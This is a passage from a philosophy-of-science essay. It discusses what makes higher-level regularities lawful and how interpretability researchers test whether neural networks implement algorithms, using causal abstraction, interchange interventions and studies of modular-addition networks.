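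But the starting pattern also implies that the halt cell comes on at generation 177,000, and nobody would call that a law. We need a way to decide which initial facts are robust enough, and Hicks argues that nobody has found a principled one. The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer have the most developed proposal. They add two things to the laws of physics: the fact that the universe began in a state of very low entropy, and a probability distribution over the microstates compatible with that state. On their view, laws of the special sciences are regularities that this combination makes highly probable.

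Hicks objects that this leaves out laws that depend on historical accidents, such as those of population genetics, which were not especially probable at the beginning. Loewer responds by updating the probabilities on the world's large-scale state as history goes on. But then every true large-scale generalisation gets a probability of 1, including accidental ones. The first problem is extreme for the Life machine, since random starting cells would almost never form a working machine.

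### Laws that govern

Other philosophers think that laws do more than summarise. David Armstrong held that a law is a relation of necessitation between properties, so that being F makes it necessary to be G. Alexander Bird holds that properties have their powers essentially, so that nothing could have a negative charge without repelling electrons. Tim Maudlin takes laws to be basic features of the world that need no analysis. On all these views, laws and summaries differ in kind, so making a summary briefer or stronger could not turn it into a law.

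Suppose someone films the doubling machine's run on a computer and plays the film back. The two histories are the same frame by frame, so any summary of one is also a summary of the other. But turning off a cell in the running program can change everything that follows, while a scratch that turns off a cell in one frame of the film doesn't affect the next frame. This difference is a natural reason to say that the rule governs the program but only describes the film.

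A defender of the best-system view can reasonably reply that the best system has to summarise the whole world, including the computer and the projector, and that the facts about those differ. The two sides disagree instead about whether two complete worlds could agree in every particular fact but have different laws. Armstrong would allow this, and Lewis would not. No experiment could settle the disagreement, because the two worlds would share the result of every experiment.

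The choice makes only a limited difference for the halt cell. According to Hicks, many who believe in necessity in nature find it only in the laws of fundamental physics. They would say that the Life rule made the halt cell come on, and that the table describes a consequence of the rule. A best-system theorist who admits only the basic axioms as laws would agree about the table, but would not say that the rule made the cell come on.

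### Lawbooks for the special sciences

Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen's Better Best System loosens the best-system view by allowing each science its own vocabulary. On this view, the laws of economics are the best summary of the facts in the language of economics, whose terms need not come from physics. The machine's table could then be a law in the vocabulary of states and symbols, while the Life rule is a law in the vocabulary of cells.

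Hicks calls views like this "anarchist", and the ones that derive every law from physics "imperialist". His main worry about the anarchists is that separately compiled lawbooks may make conflicting predictions about what *would* happen. Suppose somebody had turned off a few cells in the gun that supplies the signal glider. The description in terms of states and symbols would be unchanged, so it would still predict that the machine halts and signals on schedule. But the description in terms of cells shows that the gun may fall apart and the halt cell stay off. The second prediction is the one to trust, but the reason involves guns and cells, which can't be described in terms of states and symbols. Similarly, economists cannot describe in economic terms the asteroid that would upset their forecasts.

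Hicks's alternative, which he calls democratic, is one lawbook for all the sciences. Each science proposes its own laws, but the book is judged as a whole on three things:

- its accuracy;
- how wide a range of starting information it can be applied to;
- whether its laws apply repeatedly, so that people can learn them in one situation and use them in another.

Fundamental physics is very accurate but has poor range, because it yields predictions only for people who know the exact microstate. Someone who knows only that cream has been added to coffee can't use it to predict that the two will mix, since some microstates compatible with that information lead to something bizarre. The Life rule has the same limitation. Someone who knows only that the machine is in S2 with a 0 under its head can't apply the rule, because countless grids fit that description, and in some of them a stray glider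 is about to hit a gun. The table gives an immediate prediction, but it is occasionally wrong. Hicks would include higher-level laws as long as the gain in range outweighs the loss of accuracy.

This is the most useful of the best-system proposals for machines like Rendell's, partly because it allows lawfulness to come in degrees. A lawbook for an infinite grid would hardly need an entry for a single doubling machine, but might need one if the grid were full of them. However, the proposal makes lawhood depend on who uses the lawbook. Hicks has in mind a reader who often lacks detailed information and can't work out every consequence of what she knows. A reader who could see every cell and calculate instantly would have no use for the table.

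### Why there are any higher-level regularities

All of these proposals assume that the special sciences have regularities to find. Geologists can generalise about mountains even though the particles in them move in unimaginably complicated ways. In 1997 Fodor asked "why is there anything except physics?" and admitted that he didn't even know how to think about the question.

Harjit Bhogal argues that deriving the regularities from physics one at a time wouldn't remove the puzzle. If a coin lands heads a hundred times in a row, explaining each toss separately still leaves the run looking like a coincidence. His own answer is that people could define an enormous number of properties, so some are bound to figure in simple regularities. The special sciences study the *natural* properties, and on the accounts of naturalness he favours, a property is natural partly because it figures in such regularities.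 In one version, natural properties form clusters whose members explain one another, as prices, preferences and demand do in economics. In Rendell's machine, the state, the scanned symbol and the head's position form such a cluster, but whether the number of live cells is prime doesn't belong to one.

Bhogal considers the objection that this makes higher-level regularities too easy to find, and is willing to accept that they would exist in almost any world. But a property with a simple law may need a definition as long as the history it describes, like the table that matches meaningless flickering to the steps of a doubling machine. His argument gives us reason to expect that some properties have laws, but not that people can measure so many of those properties.

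Strevens's contribution to the same collection is better suited to that problem. He asks why small details so often fail to affect large-scale behaviour, which Strevens calls *semi-detachment*. Take *x* prey and *y* predators:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=Rx-Pxy,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=Qxy-Sy.$$

Prey breed at rate *R*, and predators die at rate *S*. The other two terms stand for predation, which removes prey and feeds new predators. Both populations hold steady when there are *x* = *S*/*Q* prey and *y* = *R*/*P* predators. A poison that kills both species at an extra rate *k* raises *S* and lowers *R* by that amount, so the steady number of prey rises to (*S* + *k*)/*Q* and that of predators falls to (*R* − *k*)/*P*. Predicting this doesn't require knowing where any animal is, although an animal's position can affect whether it lives or dies.

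His explanation is that the details cancel out, as they do in coin tossing. The share of heads typically differs from one half by about 5 percentage points in a hundred tosses and by about 0.05 in a million. Details cancel out in other systems too if many small events drive the large-scale change, if their probabilities depend only on large-scale quantities, and if the events are nearly statistically independent. They don't have to be causally independent. Two coins that collide in mid-air affect each other, but under a wide range of conditions, learning how one landed doesn't help predict how the other did.

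Strevens contrasts Life with systems whose details cancel out, because changing one cell in Life can lead to a completely different outcome. Details don't cancel out in Rendell's machine either. The machine follows its table because Rendell designed the parts to work together.

Insensitivity to detail doesn't by itself amount to a new level, as Knox points out. An engineer can round the mass of a car to the nearest kilogram without affecting a crash calculation, but nobody would say that kilograms are a higher level than grams. Knox also requires novelty, which comes from a change of variables that brings out a dependence the old variables hid. Her simplest illustration is two equal masses *m* in a row, each attached to a wall by a spring of stiffness *k* and to each other by one of stiffness *k′*. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are their displacements, each one's motion depends on the other's. The sum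 $s=x_1+x_2$ and the difference $d=x_1-x_2$ behave independently:

$$m\ddot s=-ks,\qquad m\ddot d=-(k+2k')\,d.$$

The compression of the middle spring depends only on *d*. Knox doesn't count this as a new level, since *s* and *d* are too sensitive to the original variables, but she thinks that a small network of neurons in the lobster qualifies. The network drives three teeth in the stomach in one of two patterns, either squeezing or cutting and grinding. The current pattern explains how the lobster deals with a tough meal, and many changes to the individual neurons don't affect it. Biologists can still derive the pattern from the neurons. Whether Rendell's machine has halted is a variable of the same kind. It has two values, is unaffected by what is on the tape, and can be derived from the cells with enough work.

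## Testing an algorithm against a neural network by intervention

Rendell published the key to his machine, so anyone can look up which gliders stand for state S2. Rocks, brains and neural networks have no such key, so people have to choose one. If they can choose freely, the claim that a system implements an algorithm becomes almost empty, as Putnam argued in 1988 and the philosopher John Searle in 1992.

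The add-one machine passes through eight configurations in its run on "11", and a rock warming in the sun passes through eight physical states at eight successive moments. If the rock's states are paired in order with the machine's configurations, as with the flickering cells and the steps of the doubling machine, the rock counts as having computed the machine's answer, "111". Under other pairings, the same rock has doubled a string of ones or finished a game of chess. Philosophers call this a *triviality argument*.

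David Chalmers replied in 1996 that implementation requires more than a matching sequence. He requires a separate part of the physical system for each part of the machine's state, such as the symbol in each tape cell and the position of the head, and these physical parts must affect one another as the machine's table prescribes. This must also hold for runs that never happened. For example, if someone had added another 1 to the tape, the machine would have produced "1111". Nobody can identify the part of the rock that stands for that tape cell, or change it to get the new answer.

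### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this requirement exact by describing both the algorithm and the physical system as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of certain other variables. Running the model means evaluating these functions in order. An intervention replaces one variable's function with a constant before the run.

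An *exact transformation* consists of two translations. The first, $\tau$, turns states of the low-level model $L$ into states of the high-level model $H$. The second, $\omega$, does the same for interventions. Together they must satisfy

$$\tau\bigl(\text{Run}(L_i)\bigr)=\text{Run}\bigl(H_{\omega(i)}\bigr)$$

for every low-level intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. In other words, intervening on the system and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. This extends the commuting condition for block laws from starting rows to interventions.

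A *constructive abstraction* is an exact transformation that keeps the parts separate, as Chalmers wanted. Each high-level variable has its own set of low-level variables and its own map from their values to its value. The sets don't overlap, and some low-level variables may belong to none of them.

### A network that compares pairs

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit that has four inputs, $A_1$ to $A_4$, each 0 or 1. The variable $B_1$ is 1 if $A_1$ and $A_2$ match, and $B_2$ is 1 if $A_3$ and $A_4$ match. The output $C$ is 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ match. So the circuit outputs 1 for 0011, where both pairs match, and for 0110, where neither does. Psychologists use a picture version of this task because it requires comparing two comparisons. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

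A small neural network implements the circuit. Each of its units multiplies the previous layer's values by fixed weights and adds them up. It outputs the sum, or 0 if the sum is negative, a rule known as *ReLU*. The first layer has four units:

$$h_1=\max(0,x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\max(0,x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\max(0,x_4-x_3).$$

Let $p=h_1+h_2$ and $q=h_3+h_4$. Since the inputs are 0 or 1, $p$ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and $q$ does the same for the second pair. The second layer computes $\max(0,p-q)$, $\max(0,q-p)$, $p$ and $q$. The last unit combines these into

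$$y=\max\bigl(0,\ |p-q|-0.99(p+q)\bigr).$$

| First pair | Second pair | *p* | *q* | *y* | Circuit's output *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| differ | match | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| match | differ | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| differ | differ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The *alignment map* is the rule that matches internal states of the network to states of the algorithm. In this map, $B_1$ is 1 if $h_1=h_2$, $B_2$ is 1 if $h_3=h_4$, and $C$ is 1 if $y$ is 0. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to the second layer.

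Researchers test the map with *interchange interventions*, also called activation patching. They run the network on one input, record the values of the units that stand for $B_1$, and write those values into a run on another input. They also transfer the value of $B_1$ between two runs of the circuit and compare the outputs. For example, on 1000 the first pair differs, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ are 1 and 0. Writing these values into a run on 0011 makes $p=1$ and $q=0$, so $y$ is 0.01 and the network's answer changes from 1 to 0. The circuit's answer also changes from 1 to 0 when $B_1$ does.

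*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Here it is 100%. Everything after the first layer depends only on $p$ and $q$, so the four rows of the table cover every possible swap.

The network and the circuit can give different answers when units are set to values that no input produces. Suppose an experimenter sets $h_1$ and $h_2$ to 1 while the second pair matches. The units are equal, so the map gives $B_1=1$ and the circuit's answer is 1. But $p=2$ and $y=2-1.98=0.02$, so the network's answer is 0. The map therefore has to exclude this state, just as the map for Rendell's machine excludes most grids.

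### Changing the variables first

The weights of that network were chosen by hand. In a trained network, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors on examples, and single units often don't represent anything in particular. Geiger and colleagues report an earlier attempt to find the circuit in a network trained on the matching task. No sets of units fit the circuit, but it did fit after the researchers rotated the axes they used to describe a layer's activity. Knox's two masses are a simple comparison, since the sum and difference of their displacements behave independently while the original displacements don't.

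Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a reversible change of variables before the search for a constructive abstraction. The result then depends on which changes are allowed. In their second example circuit, $D_1$ tests whether the first pair matches, $D_2$ computes the final answer from all four inputs, and the output copies $D_2$. Nothing uses $D_1$, so this circuit doesn't seem to compare the results of the two comparisons. But $D_1$ equals $D_2$ exactly when the second pair matches, so the original algorithm fits if we treat $D_1$ as $B_1$ and "$D_1$ equals $D_2$" as $B_2$.

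But interventions then become strange. Setting $B_1$ to 1 now means fixing $D_1$ at 1 and rewiring $D_2$ so that it tests only the second pair. Many people would say that this changes the circuit into one that implements the algorithm, and I think it is hard to call that a discovery about the original circuit.

### What happens when any map is allowed

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the triviality problem returns if every reversible change of variables counts. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network under interchange interventions, given five assumptions:

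- The possible inputs form a list, as all finite texts do.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activity that leads to it.
- The network has a unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order, and at least one spare unit in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

They argue that these assumptions are reasonable for real networks. For instance, they prove that a transformer (the usual design for language models) with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second, if one ignores rounding.

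In outline, the proof relies on every input having its own pattern of activity. A map can therefore label each pattern with the value $B_1$ should have for that input. A swap then usually creates a combination that no input produces, such as "$B_1=0$" together with the rest of the description of 0011. The map can turn this combination back into any unused pattern, so we can choose one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. Building such a map takes complete knowledge of the network and its inputs, which Sutter and colleagues call an extreme form of overfitting.

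They also tested whether a computer can find such maps in practice. They used a network with three layers of 16 units and a version of the matching task in which each item is a list of four numbers. A program learned the maps from 1.28 million swaps, and they were tested on 10,000 others. With rotations, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the separate comparisons are hard to find there. With flexible non-linear maps, accuracy was close to 100% in every layer. Non-linear maps reached over 80% even on untrained networks with random weights.

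Sutter and colleagues got more striking results with language models. The task is to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". The proposed algorithm uses one internal variable to record whether the giver was named first, then outputs the other name. They tested it on four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with published training checkpoints. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learn the task, yet non-linear maps scored 100% on random-weight versions of all four. The largest model begins to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including the one before training. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

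These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A model with random weights cannot determine who gave what to whom, but it outputs the right name once somebody intervenes through the map, so this ability must come from the map.

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm was correct because they had trained it into the network. The task uses six lists of numbers, and there are two equivalent ways to do it:

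$$(P\text{ and }Q)\text{ or }(Q\text{ and }R)\qquad\text{or}\qquad Q\text{ and }(P\text{ or }R),$$

where *P*, *Q* and *R* say whether the first, second and third pair match. They trained one network to hold the two bracketed values of the first formula in its second layer. Rotations gave the correct algorithm a perfect score there and the other about 75%. With non-linear maps the difference almost disappeared. When they trained a network on the second formula instead, rotations gave the wrong algorithm about 65%, and non-linear maps gave both a perfect score.

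Even non-linear maps failed for one matching-task algorithm, which keeps a copy of the first item and does all the comparing at the end. Their accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. A map could fit 1,000 training swaps with over 99% accuracy, but with 1.28 million, its accuracy on those swaps never exceeded 55%. So the theorem's guarantee that a map exists does not mean that one can be found.

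### Do such maps explain anything?

Geiger and colleagues accept that, under such a map, the network implements the algorithm. The map shows how to control the network as the algorithm predicts, which is all that an interventionist account like Woodward's requires. They deny that this makes the algorithm a good explanation. People usually want to know what a system will do with untried inputs. If a child uses the circuit's method to compare pairs of shapes and faces, and she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. A map that has little to do with how the network works gives no reason to expect the same of the network.

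Another experiment by Sutter and colleagues tests this reply. In their main language experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names the maps had been trained on. When they instead trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another, they found no working map for the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. For the trained model, a non-linear map was still perfect and a rotation did reasonably well. As we would expect if the reply is right, the map for the random model depended on particular names, while the trained model has something that works for names in general.

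The other experiments support the reply less. In the matching tasks the items are random numbers, so almost every test input is new. Non-linear maps still scored over 80% on untrained networks and nearly 100% for an algorithm other than the one trained into the network. Success on new inputs of the same kind is therefore not enough to show that a network implements an algorithm. The change of names was a harder test because it took the map outside the range of its training examples.

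Another response is to allow only rotations and other linear maps. This is partly justified, because each unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum, and linear maps did pick out the right algorithm in the experiment with a known answer. But Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences, that represent a symbol by the direction of a pattern of activity and the symbol's position by the pattern's size. A linear search could miss an algorithm that uses such a code. Sutter and colleagues call the broader problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Strict limits on the map may hide real structure, but loose limits let almost any algorithm pass the test, and nobody has a principled way to choose between them.

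Millhouse's proposal about patterns suggests a partial answer, which is to count the complexity of the map against the explanation. The Pythia results fit this well. Before training, only complex maps matched the model to the algorithm, but as training went on, maps with one or two layers became sufficient. This drop in required complexity seems to be better evidence of learning than the accuracy of the best map, which hardly changed. However, the proposal doesn't specify how much complexity is too much.

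An algorithm that fits a network perfectly isn't always the explanation people want. Suppose a network treats one particular pair of different items as a match. An algorithm with that exception built in fits the network exactly, while the plain matching circuit fits it only approximately. But under the algorithm with the exception, the network's answer for that pair is not a mistake. Geiger and colleagues point out that with the plain circuit, we can say that the network *misrepresents* the pair, and that this is why its answer is wrong.

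### Checking the tests on systems people understand

Researchers can observe and change every unit of a neural network, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed that such access doesn't guarantee understanding. They applied the standard causal and statistical methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor they could observe completely. Engineers had designed the chip in modules and knew how it worked, but the methods didn't produce a meaningful account of its organisation.

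Knowing the answer in advance makes such a failure visible. Méloux and colleagues use this principle in a benchmark of ten systems, each with a hand-made map to its accepted explanation. They broke these explanations by changing the explanations themselves, the maps, or the conditions under which the systems run.

| System | Lower level | Explanation | Examples of how they broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
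| Gas | 128 particles | ideal gas law or Van der Waals equation | wrong power of temperature; gas too dense or too cold |
| Predators and prey | individual animals | Lotka–Volterra equations | prey breed 1.5 times too fast in the equations; animals age |
| Heat in one dimension | 1,000 wandering particles | heat equation | heat spreads at rate zero in the equation |
| Heat in two dimensions | vibrating lattice | heat equation | rate ten times too high |
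| Magnet | simulated atoms with spins | Ising model | strength of interaction doubled |
| Transformer | network compiled from a program | the program, which ranks numbers | ranking reversed |
| Fly embryo | gene network in six cells | a signal switches on a gene in neighbouring cells | map uses cells that aren't neighbours |
| Adder | values on single wires | two-bit addition | one logical operation replaced by another |
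| Half-adder | transistor voltages | logic gates | the same kind of replacement |
| MOS 6502 processor | transistors or gates | gates or instructions | one bit of a register stuck at 0 |

For every system except the gas and the processor, they also made a broken version by adding random noise.

Their own score, the *causal abstraction error*, measures how far the two sides of the exact transformation equation differ on average:

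$$\text{error}=\text{average over interventions }i\text{ of }D\Bigl(\text{Run}\bigl(H_{\omega(i)}\bigr),\ \tau\bigl(\text{Run}(L_i)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

Here *D* measures the difference between two results. The experimenter can pick a high-level intervention and carry it out in a randomly chosen low-level way, or pick a low-level intervention and translate it into a high-level one. Some interventions also randomise the parts that the explanation leaves out. The explanation implies that these parts make no difference, so any effect they have adds to the error.

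For example, suppose a system is explained by saying that *x* is copied to *m* and *m* to *y*, and that two other variables, *a* and *b*, do nothing. This is true of one version of the system, but in a broken version, *y* is 1 if *m* is 1 or if exactly one of *a* and *b* is 1. In normal runs *a* and *b* are always equal, so the two versions behave identically, even when the experimenter intervenes on *x* and *m*. But if the experimenter sets *a* and *b* at random, the broken version's *y* differs from the explanation's prediction half the time when *m* is 0.

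Méloux and colleagues made six small tests of this sort, each with a sound and a broken version. The causal abstraction error detected all six faults. Without interventions on the omitted parts, it missed two faults, the one above and one in which a hidden food supply affected the number of prey. Interchange intervention accuracy detected only two. None of the scores based on matching outputs, sensitivity to inputs or information detected the faults consistently.

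The evidence for testing omitted parts comes mainly from these small examples. At most two of the ten larger systems have omitted parts that the test can change, so the two versions of the score are practically the same for the others. The test is logically sound, but the benchmark provides less evidence of how much the test matters in large systems.

Measuring the error under intervention also shows where an explanation stops working. In a thin gas, the error was about 0.02 for the ideal gas law and 0.01 for the Van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size of the particles and the attraction between them. As the density rose, the ideal gas law failed first, and at high density the error was close to 1 for both. Like the laws of ice in Abbott's comparison, both laws hold within a range of conditions.

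About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the broken explanations, but rare errors take more. In one test on the compiled transformer, the false explanation gave the wrong rank only when the first number in the list was the smallest, which happens on average in one of every 15 lists of 15 numbers. The number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the list, regardless of the network's size. In general, the number of interventions needed to find an error is inversely proportional to the fraction of cases it affects.

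All of these results take the map as given. In another of the six small tests, the system computes $m=2x$ and $z=m+3$, while the broken explanation has $m=3x$ and $z=\tfrac23m+3$. Both give $z=2x+3$, but setting *m* to 6 gives $z=9$ in the system and $z=7$ in the explanation, so the causal abstraction error rejects the explanation. An interchange intervention test that compares only outputs misses the fault. Copying *m* from a run with $x=3$ sets it to 6 in the system and 9 in the explanation, and both then give $z=9$.

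But a different map would make this explanation correct. If each value of *m* in the system counts as 1.5 times that value in the explanation, the two agree under every intervention. The error can be zero both for a harmless change of units like this one and for the contrived maps that fit an algorithm to a random network. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't rule out contrived maps. They could fix the maps in advance because they already knew the explanations, whereas someone studying a trained network usually has to look for the algorithm and the map at the same time.

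## Trained networks whose algorithm has been worked out

For a few small networks, researchers have found the algorithm and how it maps onto the network, in enough detail that anyone can check their findings against the weights. The tasks are simple, such as adding two numbers, so the right answers are already known and researchers only have to explain how the weights produce them.

### Addition as rotation

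Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add modulo 113. Sums wrap around at 113 as hours do at 12, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained their main network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got the training pairs right and the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call *grokking*.

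From the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network adds. It places each number *n* on a circle, *kn*/113 of a turn from the start, where the whole number *k* is the circle's *frequency*. It then combines the sines and cosines of the two angles according to the school formulas

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y,\qquad \sin(x+y)=\sin x\cos y+\cos x\sin y,$$

which give the position of the sum. Each possible answer gets a score, the cosine of the angle between its own position and the sum's. The right answer scores 1.

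On a single circle, some wrong answers score almost as high. With *k* = 14, the number 100 lies at 44/113 of a turn and 20 at 54/113, so the sum is at 98/113. The right answer, 7, is there too, but 15 is at 97/113 and scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles and adds up the scores. Here are some of the scores for 100 + 20, if all the circles have equal weight:

| Answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
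|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 23 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer gets more than 2.59, so 7 wins easily.

The real network gives 113 scores for each pair, or about 1.44 million numbers, and a weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of their variance. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the network performed much worse. When they removed everything except the five, its *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces, fell by 70%. So the description leaves out part of what the network does, and the network performs better without that part.

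Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers detect progress during training that did not appear in the network's accuracy. They measured how well the network would do at each stage with only the five frequencies, and this began to improve thousands of passes before the network got the unseen pairs right. However, they could compute the measure only in hindsight, because they had to get the five frequencies from the finished network.

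### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a second algorithm in networks that add modulo 59. They call Nanda's algorithm the clock. It has to multiply values from the two inputs, which a transformer can do by varying how strongly it attends to each. When Zhong and colleagues kept attention constant, the network instead took the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle.

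This works because of a fact about circles. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 6 + 10 all come to 4, and the midpoints of all three pairs lie on the line from 2 to 8. Every sum has its own line through the centre, and the lines divide the disc into slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the pizza. It fails for opposite numbers. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, though the sums are different. With *w* = 2π*k*/59, the scores for an answer *c* on one circle are

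$$\text{clock: }\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr)\qquad\text{pizza: }\bigl|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\bigr|\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by cutting each network down to a single circle. The pizza network then got only 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles. Its single-circle version failed at particular values of *a* − *b*, as the formula predicts, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*. Two networks that both add correctly can therefore fail in different ways, and predicting how requires knowing the algorithm each one uses.

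More recent papers dispute whether these are really two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number by its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Since 113 is prime, it has no such divisors, but each circle still narrows down the answers. The circle with *k* = 14 favours 7, 15, 23 and others at steps of 8, and the other circles favour different sets, so only the right answer is at the top of every set.

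McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus. By their formula, six randomly chosen frequencies give the right answer for modulus 113 at least a 95% chance of leading by more than a tenth of its own score. For a modulus of a million, fourteen are enough. In the clock, pizza and simpler networks they trained, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically.

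In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained networks. They also examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as an example of the clock algorithm and the other of the pizza algorithm. In both, the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention formed a disc of midpoints, as in the pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

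Yet *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports networks that look more like clocks than Zhong and colleagues' own example. Zhong and colleagues measured how little the right answer's score depends on *a* − *b*, and got 0.17 for their pizza and 0.85 for their clock. The new networks, which add modulo 31, all reach at least 0.976. The paper also warns against relying on a good fit to the clock formula, since the formula explains 81% of the variance even in an artificial pizza's scores.

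These findings are compatible, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied mainly the first layer, while the measure uses the final scores. A network can start from midpoints and still end with clock-like scores. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explain how in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. Their pizza networks add weaker circles at twice each main frequency, which make up for the failures on opposite numbers.

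So the number of algorithms depends on how detailed the description is. "Narrow down the answers with several circles" covers all these networks and predicts roughly how many frequencies they need. Predicting which sums will go wrong if somebody removes a circle requires the more detailed account.

Whether a network's algorithm looks simple also depends on the terms used to describe it. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to need every frequency, which suggested that they had no simple algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they seemed this way because they had been analysed with waves suited to addition. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers therefore means adding their exponents, and relabelling the numbers by exponent left only a few frequencies.

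### Proofs that use an explanation

An explanation can pass every test and still leave out something important. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) therefore sets a stricter standard, using an explanation to prove from the weights that the network is right on at least a certain share of all possible inputs. Running the network on every input would also prove this, so an explanation is useful only if it makes the proof shorter.

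One study trained 151 transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks got 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs right. In these networks, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and the network copies whichever number gets the most attention. Given 50, 49, 10 and 3, about 77% of the attention goes to 50 and nearly all the rest to 49, so the output is 50.

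Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Check pairs, using the fact that larger numbers get more attention | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
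| Also simplify the attention and a minor path around it | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first. It relies on a theorem that if the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the inputs that mix them. The later proofs use more of the explanation but guarantee less. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that the explanation fitted more closely.

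Small errors with no visible pattern are the main obstacle to a useful proof. In the table of how much attention each number pays to each other number, one pattern, "larger numbers get more", is about 620 times as strong as the next. But the table is a product of several matrices, and when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the parts they left out combined in the worst possible way. This made the possible error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

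A simpler case shows why this happens. If a hundred independent errors are each +0.01 or −0.01, they mostly cancel, as coin tosses do in Strevens's account. Their total is typically about 0.1, but it could be 1. A proof about a particular network can't assume that the network's errors are independent, so it has to allow for the worst case. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of the typical case.

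Yip and colleagues applied the method to the pizza networks. Earlier work had shown that a layer of neurons doubles the frequency of its input, but only by running the layer on every input. They found that the layer approximates the integral

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\bigl[\cos\bigl(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\bigr)\bigr]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos\bigl(k(a+b-c)\bigr),$$

where *k* now includes the factor 2π/59. Each neuron supplies one rectangle of the area under the curve. With this explanation, they could bound the layer's error without trying all the pairs.

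Larger models are much harder. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) builds proofs from a *crosscoder*, a second network that describes a model's activity at many layers as a combination of a few features. If a layer can enlarge the difference between two inputs by at most a factor of *K*, the bound on the error after that layer is *K* times the previous bound plus the new error the layer adds. With *K* = 2 and a new error of 0.01 per layer, the bound passes 10 after ten layers. The paper gets meaningful bounds for single layers of a small story-writing model, but not for the whole model.

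*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test of both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. The test has an advantage over description length because it counts the computing time that a higher-level account saves even when the weights are completely known. But a weak guarantee can mean either that the explanation is wrong or that it is right about everything except how the small errors combine.

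### Belief states

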